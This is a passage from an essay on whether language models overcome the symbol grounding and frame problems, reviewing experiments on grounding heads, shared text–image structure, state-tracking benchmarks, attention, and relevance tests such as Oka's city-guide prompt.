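| 500 | 0.07 | 9.34 | 9.34 | 9.34 |
| 5,000 | 2.28 | 6.38 | 6.39 | 6.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.09 | 5.30 | 5.29 | 5.86 |
| 20,000 | 6.71 | 4.77 | 4.76 | 5.62 |

By the end, switching off about seven aggregate heads roughly halved the typical probability of the correct word, while switching off seven others made no difference. Wu and colleagues also identified *gather heads*, mostly in layers 3 and 4, which collect information from earlier words at the scene token. Switching those off did no harm, perhaps because the test sentences were simple.

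These interventions show that the network uses the scene token to predict the spoken one. But both are tokens, and a person who had watched the child wrote the notes. The network learned to connect one vocabulary with another, much as Harnad's learner with a Chinese dictionary connects characters with other characters. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their work could count as a study of *symbol binding*, or how symbols become connected to one another. The result supports an account of meaning as relations among words, and Searle's man could learn the same relations among squiggles and squoggles.

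### The same experiment with photographs

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs instead of notes, using a collection of pictures with questions and answers about them. A vision network called DINOv2 turned each patch of a photograph into a vector, a list of continuous values rather than an item from a fixed vocabulary, and the language model received these vectors directly. DINOv2 had learned from images without captions, so no one had taught it which images to call horses. To make the mismatched pictures, the researchers used an image generator to replace the object in question.

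The gain was smaller than with written notes, but it still grew during training. The researchers used a stricter definition here, requiring at least 70% of a head's influence from the picture to come from the patches that contained the object. After 300,000 steps, switching off these heads raised the average surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off the same number of other heads raised it only to 8.11. After 20,000 steps the two results had been almost equal, so the special role of these heads developed later. Wu and colleagues found similar heads in LLaVA, a larger model for text and images, but did not systematically intervene on it.

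This version comes closer to meeting Harnad's demand for input from real objects. Light from a real object reached a camera, the vision network turned the picture into vectors, and those vectors affected which name the model produced. DINOv2's vectors serve some of the functions that Harnad assigned to categorical representations. The result also fits the selection theory, because training for better predictions increased the number of heads that carry the information. However, the training selected for predicting what people say about pictures.

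Harnad would still want more than names. This experiment tested only single nouns, not whether a model that had learned "horse" and "stripes" from photographs could then recognize a zebra from a description. Searle would say, as he said about the robot's camera, that the patches only give the man in the room more numbers. Wu and colleagues' interventions can't refute this objection, since they trace what causes the model's output, and Searle never denied that programs have causes and effects.

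### How much structure text and images share

For the shared structure on which Ramidi and Scharp rely, the usual measure comes from Huh and colleagues. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture they found the ten others with the most similar vectors in a vision network, and for its caption the ten others with the most similar vectors in a language model. The score is the share of neighbors that the two lists have in common:

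score = (number of shared neighbors) / 10

If a photograph of a horse and its caption share two of their ten neighbors, that pair scores 0.2. The average would be about 0.01 by chance and 1 if the neighbors always matched. The highest average Huh and colleagues found was 0.16, and better language models tended to score higher. They left open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement.

They also gave a mathematical reason to expect agreement. Some networks learn by distinguishing pairs of things that occurred together from random pairs. The best solution to this task makes the similarity of two things *a* and *b* equal, apart from a constant, to

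log [ P(*a* | *b*) / P(*a*) ]

If saddles appear in 1% of all scenes but in 20% of scenes with horses, the value is log 20, or about 3. If every event had exactly one description and exactly one picture, this value would be the same for text and images, and both kinds of network would learn the same similarities. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real data don't meet this condition. No photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a description leaves out most of what it is like to watch a solar eclipse.

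Newer tests have narrowed the claim considerably. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can appear more similar by chance, partly because researchers search more pairs of layers for the best match. They corrected for this by shuffling the captions many times and counting only similarity beyond what shuffled captions produce. The correction lowered the correlation between the language model's capability and one measure of overall arrangement from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbors stayed near 0.85. Text and image networks therefore tend to place the same items close together, but not at the same distances.

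*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that even the agreement about neighbors is coarse. A collection of only 1,024 items may contain few cars, so both networks choose the same ones as neighbors for a picture of a car. When Koepke and colleagues searched 15 million items, the score for agreement between text and images fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the size of the collection doesn't explain the fall. When the researchers counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbors, instead of the nearest ten, agreement between text and images stayed stable.

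Koepke and colleagues also found that, among the most recent language models, those that did better on reasoning tests no longer agreed more with vision networks. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute this partly to poor captions. When they used careful descriptions written by people, scores rose above 0.3, and models that did better on a test of general knowledge again agreed more with vision networks. This trend held even when they cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length. Two networks of the same kind still scored higher, at about 0.5. However, Herbst and colleagues used 1,024 items and ten neighbors, the setting in which Koepke and colleagues found that the score measures only coarse agreement. Their results therefore do not show that text and image networks agree on fine distinctions.

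Coarse agreement is still useful to a theory that connects words to things through shared structure. Ramidi and Scharp describe a simulation by Aho and colleagues in which a program started with about 21 words correctly matched to pictures. Given two new words and two new pictures, it paired them correctly about 80% of the time by comparing their similarities to those already matched. With 83 matched words, it reached about 90%. This is close to Harnad's idea that a few grounded words can ground others, except that the program used similarity instead of definitions. Shared structure would help much less with finer distinctions. In one of Koepke and colleagues' illustrations, the vision network groups a car with others in the same pose, while the language model groups it with others of the same make.

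Joining the two kinds of network gives a more practical test than comparing them. Huh and colleagues describe work from 2022 in which Merullo and colleagues connected a vision network to a language model through a single linear map, and the combination could describe pictures and answer questions about them. Harnad had objected to adding a camera to a finished symbol system, but Merullo and colleagues did much the same, and the connection was simple. However, the vision network had already learned from images to do most of the recognition.

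## Whether learned systems still face the frame problem

Grounded representations alone would not have saved R1's battery, because the robot never used what it knew about the bomb. A network that has learned to recognize bombs could fail in the same way.

Learning removes the part of the frame problem that required somebody to state what an action leaves unchanged. It doesn't guarantee that the system will keep correct track of what has changed and what hasn't. People still disagree about how far it solves the problem of finding the relevant part of what the system knows in a situation that nobody has described in advance.

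### Tracking change without frame axioms

The network that Li and colleagues trained on Othello moves learned from training alone to change its representation of the board where a move flips discs and keep it the same elsewhere. Nobody wrote a frame axiom for it.

One advantage of a hand-written planner like STRIPS is that it copies every fact that an action's description doesn't mention, so it can't change the color of a wall by accident. A language model that describes a situation in words has no such rule. It writes each new description token by token, so every line about something that hasn't changed is another chance to make a mistake.

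In *ProRAC*, Wu and Liu (2025) tested language models on problems of this kind. A typical problem gives the positions of some crates, pallets and trucks, adds that a truck drives from one depot to another, and asks whether a list of statements is now true. In the simplest version, the model gets the whole problem at once and answers directly. In another, it reasons step by step first. Their own method, also called ProRAC, splits the work into separate requests to the model and uses no logic program for the reasoning. The model first extracts the starting situation, the actions and the question. Then, for each action in turn, it checks that the action is possible and writes out the new state of every object. Finally, it compares the resulting state with the question.

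The researchers tested three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. On easy block-stacking problems with at most five actions, GPT-4o got between 89% and 97% right when asked directly and 100% with ProRAC. ActionReasoningBench, a harder collection, has up to 19 actions per problem. The table gives the percentage of its "state tracking" questions that GPT-4o answered correctly. These questions ask whether many statements are true after the last action.

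| Setting | Direct question | Step-by-step reasoning | ProRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 74 | 39 | 95 |
| Driverlog | 80 | 80 | 83 |
| Grippers | 83 | 83 | 90 |
| Mystery | 74 | 64 | 86 |
| Satellite | 67 | 67 | 84 |
| Spanner | 72 | 75 | 94 |
| Visitall | 80 | 87 | 53 |

ProRAC helped in every setting except Visitall, but each setting had few questions. The Visitall scores are consistent with 15 questions, of which the model would have answered 8 correctly with ProRAC and 12 when asked directly. Wu and Liu found and corrected errors in the benchmark's answer key but couldn't check every item.

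The weakest model, GPT-4o-mini, often did worse with ProRAC than without it. In the Depots setting, it scored lower on all four kinds of question. One likely reason is that each step starts from the previous step's description, so an early mistake carries through to the end. If a model updates the description correctly 98% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it has a 68% chance of having a correct description after 19 actions. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 98%.

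Wu and Liu sorted the typical mistakes by the classical problems they resemble, but did not count them. They classed a mistake under the frame problem when a model changed objects unrelated to the action or failed to change one that the action affected. The ramification problem covered missed side effects. For example, when someone moved a block from on top of another block to the table, a model recorded that the moved block was clear, meaning nothing was on top of it, but missed that the block it had been on was now clear too. Mistakes fell under the qualification problem when a model failed to recognize that an action's conditions were met, or added conditions of its own and wrongly declared the action impossible.

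The comparison with the qualification problem is loose. No one can list every condition for crossing a river in McCarthy's rowboat, but in these puzzles the researchers stipulate a complete list. A model that adds a condition has misread the puzzle, though considering further conditions might be sensible when crossing a real river.

An ordinary program could easily fix the frame errors by copying the old description, as STRIPS does, and using the model only to predict the changes. This would preserve facts that should stay the same, but it wouldn't correct missed side effects. If the model omitted the change to the block underneath, the program would copy an outdated line about that block.

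All three models are now well behind the best ones, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. The tests also leave out most of the wide frame problem. Wu and Liu gave the model a plain English description of each action's conditions and effects, much like a STRIPS description, so a person had already decided what was relevant.

### How attention weighs a context

A language model usually has to find what matters in its *context*, the text it has received and written so far. Transformers do this with attention. At each position in the text, the network computes three vectors, called a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. To decide how much an earlier position should influence the current one, it multiplies the current query by the earlier key, number by number, and adds up the products. It divides the sum by √*d*, where *d* is the length of the vectors, to get a score *s*. It then turns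 the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of position *i* = e^*s*ᵢ / (e^*s*₁ + e^*s*₂ + … + e^*s*ₙ)

Finally, it multiplies each position's value vector by that position's weight and adds up the results. The total is the information that the current position receives.

Suppose a text states that a bomb is on a wagon and that the walls are yellow, and the model must predict what happens when a robot pulls the wagon. In this invented example, each vector has four numbers, the current query is (2, 0, 1, 0), and only three earlier words count.

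| Earlier word | Key | Sum of products | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bomb | (2, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| wagon | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 |
| yellow | (0, 1, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

The value vector for "bomb" gets two thirds of the attention weight, though nobody wrote a rule that bombs matter more than the color of the walls. The network computes its queries and keys with parameters that training adjusted to improve its predictions.

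Attention makes ratings of relevance comparable, which Shanahan and Baars's specialist processes had no way to do. An attention head computes all its scores by the same procedure, and training makes them somewhat more likely to be correct.

Attention computes a score for every earlier word, including the irrelevant ones, but this takes far less work than R2D1's deductions. Each score requires only multiplying two short lists of numbers, and a chip can do many of these multiplications at once.

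But nothing in the procedure ensures that the weights are right. Irrelevant words never get a weight of exactly zero, and many small weights add up. If the text in the example had 100 words with a score of 0 instead of just one such word, the weight of "bomb" would fall from 0.67 to 0.07, and those 100 words would together get 0.91. Training can counteract this by producing larger differences between scores. If "bomb" had a score of 7, its weight would be 0.91 even with those 100 words in the text. A real model also has many attention heads in many layers, so one head may give a large weight to a relevant word that another head gives little weight.

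The attention scores depend on what helped with the training text, which may not be what matters now. Suppose the context adds that bombs in yellow rooms explode when moved. "Yellow" should now get a high score, but it will only if the new sentence changes the queries and keys in the right way. Attention also selects only from the context. What a model learned about bombs during training is in its weights and affects the result as the vectors pass through the layers, without anything like a search through a list of facts.

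### Arguments that networks inherit the wide problem

Some people expected neural networks to handle the frame problem easily. Haselager and Van Rappard (1998), in *Connectionism, systematicity, and the frame problem*, considered the strongest argument for this, which relies on *intrinsic representations*. An intrinsic representation has a structure that obeys the same constraints as the thing it represents. (This sense of "intrinsic" is separate from intrinsic meaning.) In a scale model of R1's room, for example, pulling the toy wagon also moves the toy bomb on top and leaves the color of the toy walls unchanged, and nobody has to write an axiom about either.

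Haselager and Van Rappard thought that neural network representations might look promising, but they doubted that networks could hold and process large amounts of complicated, structured information. Models that seemed to work on small examples might not work at a realistic size. They concluded that the frame problem was no less serious for networks than for symbol systems.

Their doubt about size was reasonable in 1998, but language models have largely removed it. A scale model of the room would still not solve all of R1's problem. After pulling the toy wagon, the robot would have to notice the bomb's new position rather than the number of times the wheels had turned. It would also have to think of trying the plan on the model first.

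The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites the philosopher Richard Samuels (2010) for the view that the problem can arise in networks. A general reason to think so is that an agent has to select what to use when it knows a great deal, has little time and might need any part of what it knows. This is true whether its knowledge consists of sentences or numerical weights.

Horgan and Tienson were more hopeful. They proposed treating a network as a dynamical system, whose whole state changes over time according to mathematical laws, and suggested that this might lead to a solution that classical programs couldn't offer. In such a network, no process has to retrieve a belief and inspect it before using it, because everything the network has learned can influence its next state. This avoids the dilemma they had posed about judging an item's relevance before retrieving it, but it doesn't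 explain why the next state should be useful. That depends on the network's training.

The philosopher Lisa Miracchi argues in *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research* (2020) that researchers misunderstood what would solve the frame problem. They tried to give a machine internal states whose formal properties mirrored what the states meant, so that the machine would behave as though it responded to meaning. Miracchi thinks intelligent agents actually respond to meaning, which is a relation between the agent and its surroundings, whereas a computation depends only on form.

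Miracchi gives the example of the rule that if a colleague invites you to dinner, you don't turn up empty-handed. The invitation might come by email or in conversation, in many different wordings, and wine, flowers or a toy for the colleague's child would all comply with the rule. But the same words from a colleague who is also a close friend might be a request for advice about inviting somebody else, and a bottle of wine you bring might be one you mean to keep. Miracchi concludes that, except in very restricted conditions, no formal rule from particular inputs to particular outputs could match the rule about dinner.

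She compares this with the way an animal keeps its temperature steady. Several mechanisms regulate temperature, and when one fails another usually compensates, so the ability is not identical with any one of them. Intelligent use of information might similarly come from coordinating computation, body and environment. Her updated frame problem is how to organize all three so that the whole agent responds to what is relevant. She is optimistic about solving it and recommends starting with simple robots and gradually extending what they can do.

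Language models have since made Miracchi's example much less convincing. Given the message and a few facts about the people involved, a current model can usually tell an invitation from a request for advice and suggest a suitable gift, and its developers didn't have to define an invitation for it to do so. Miracchi also wrote that neural networks didn't readily transfer to new problems. That was fair in 2020, but it poorly describes models that can write programs, summarize contracts and plan dinners.

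Miracchi's argument from form has a more general weakness. A single neuron responds to the chemicals and voltages around it, not to the meaning of an invitation. If many such local processes can add up to an agent that responds to meaning, then the formal character of each step in a computation doesn't show that the whole computation can't respond to meaning. Miracchi could agree, since her own theory allows computation to help produce such an agent. Her remaining claim is that computation alone isn't the same thing as an agent's use of meaning. That is closer to Searle's complaint than to Dennett's, because the designers of Dennett's robot R1 only needed it to rescue its battery.

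In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that language models have already avoided the frame problem, which he describes as the impossibility of examining every sequence of events that might be relevant. If a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences to consider. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible 500-word answers. A language model uses attention to choose one plausible token at a time, so it doesn't compare these answers.

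Heylighen thinks values make this possible. An animal's dislike of bitter tastes steers it away from poison before it has worked out any consequences. Language models, he argues, pick up human priorities along with facts, because the people who wrote their training texts concentrated on what mattered to them. If a user asks for a design for a factory that makes as many paper clips as possible, the idea of using human bodies as raw material won't come up, so the model won't have to consider and reject it.

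That is how Dennett thought a robot should ignore things. Choosing one token at a time avoids a search through every possible answer, but it doesn't make the chosen answer a good one. A plausible continuation tends to mention what people usually find relevant, so a model that excludes absurd ideas this way could also exclude an unusual idea that happens to be right, such as checking the color of the walls before moving a bomb.

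### Ten facts about a city

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tried to test directly whether models can judge relevance. The prompt casts the model as a city guide and lists ten facts, including a broken-down car, children playing in a square, free ice cream at a shopping mall, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, train delays, and mimosa in bloom. A user wants to go to the library, and the model has to decide which facts affect the route. The prompt then adds that construction has closed the path near a café, and that the user wants to take a train to a museum after the library.

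Oka gave this prompt five times to each of 12 models and to a compressed version of one of them. Each answer could earn up to 60 points, ten for each of six qualities, including the selection of relevant information and the ability to adapt. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, ChatGPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The best of the small downloadable models, Phi-3, averaged 28.0, and several others scored 10 or less.

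These scores are weak evidence. ChatGPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own, and Oka acknowledges that its grades need checking against human grades. It gave Phi-3 28 points and the compressed version of Phi-3 19, although Oka describes the content of their answers as superficially identical. Only one prompt tested the frame problem, and it contains no map, so nobody can tell whether the collapsing building is near the route.

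The task is also much easier than the one Dennett described. R1 had difficulty because nobody told it to think about the bomb, but here the prompt lists ten facts and includes an instruction to sort them. The model only has to do what R2D1 did, with a very short list.

In the other half of the test, Oka described an imaginary object called a "kluben", which is warm, soft and elastic and absorbs light, and asked the models to invent a story about it and discuss its emotions. Most scored higher here, with o3 averaging 56.6. But the grader rewarded originality and consistency, so a model could do well without any connection between its words and real objects. This half therefore doesn't test grounding in Harnad's sense.

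ProRAC lowered GPT-4o's state-tracking score in only one setting, Visitall, where problems begin by listing every connection between places. Most of these connections have no bearing on any particular move, and Wu and Liu suspect that the amount of detail made it hard for the models to extract and update what mattered. To test whether irrelevant facts caused the drop, a researcher would need to give the models the same problems with and without those facts.

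### The test of surprise in language models

Dennett's snack-making robot was supposed to be surprised if the mayonnaise turned out to be concrete. In a language model, surprisal, the negative log of a word's probability, measures something similar. Suppose a model gives "cold" a probability of 0.2 and "concrete" a probability of 0.0001 after "She dipped the knife into the mayonnaise, which was". The surprisal is then about 1.6 nats for "cold" and 9.2 for "concrete". Nobody had to store the fact that mayonnaise isn't concrete, and the model generates the expectation only when it is relevant to the text. This is much of what Dennett wanted from a solution to his installation problem.

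Surprisal is part of the answer, but it measures only how unexpected a word is. In a sentence about making a sandwich, "heirloom" might be as improbable as "concrete", but only concrete would ruin the sandwich. The model also has to determine how the unexpected word affects the task.

In Oka's city, the train delays don't matter to someone walking to the library, but they become important when the user asks to continue by train. According to the grader, o3 handled the delays well, suggesting other ways to travel and allowing extra time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet responded to the closed path but had no realistic strategy for the delays. Like R1, it had the relevant fact, in this case from the prompt, but didn't make enough use of it.

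Although o3 succeeded, the task did not fully test how models respond to surprise. The prompt included the closed path and the train journey from the start, so the models had no earlier plan to revise.

Agents built on language models do meet real surprises when they carry out long software jobs on their own. To change one feature of a large program, an agent has to find the few relevant files among thousands, and it would never finish if it got lost in irrelevant details as R1D1 did. Agents now do such work, which is better evidence about their ability to judge relevance than any score in Oka's test. It also counts heavily against the idea that a formal system can select what matters only in a tiny artificial world.

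An agent working on software can learn what is relevant from its mistakes, however. If it overlooks a file that depends on its change, a test will often fail with an error message that names the file, and the agent can then read the file and try again. Checking along the way, as Dennett thought people do, works here because mistakes do little harm, whereas R1 lost its battery after its first mistake.
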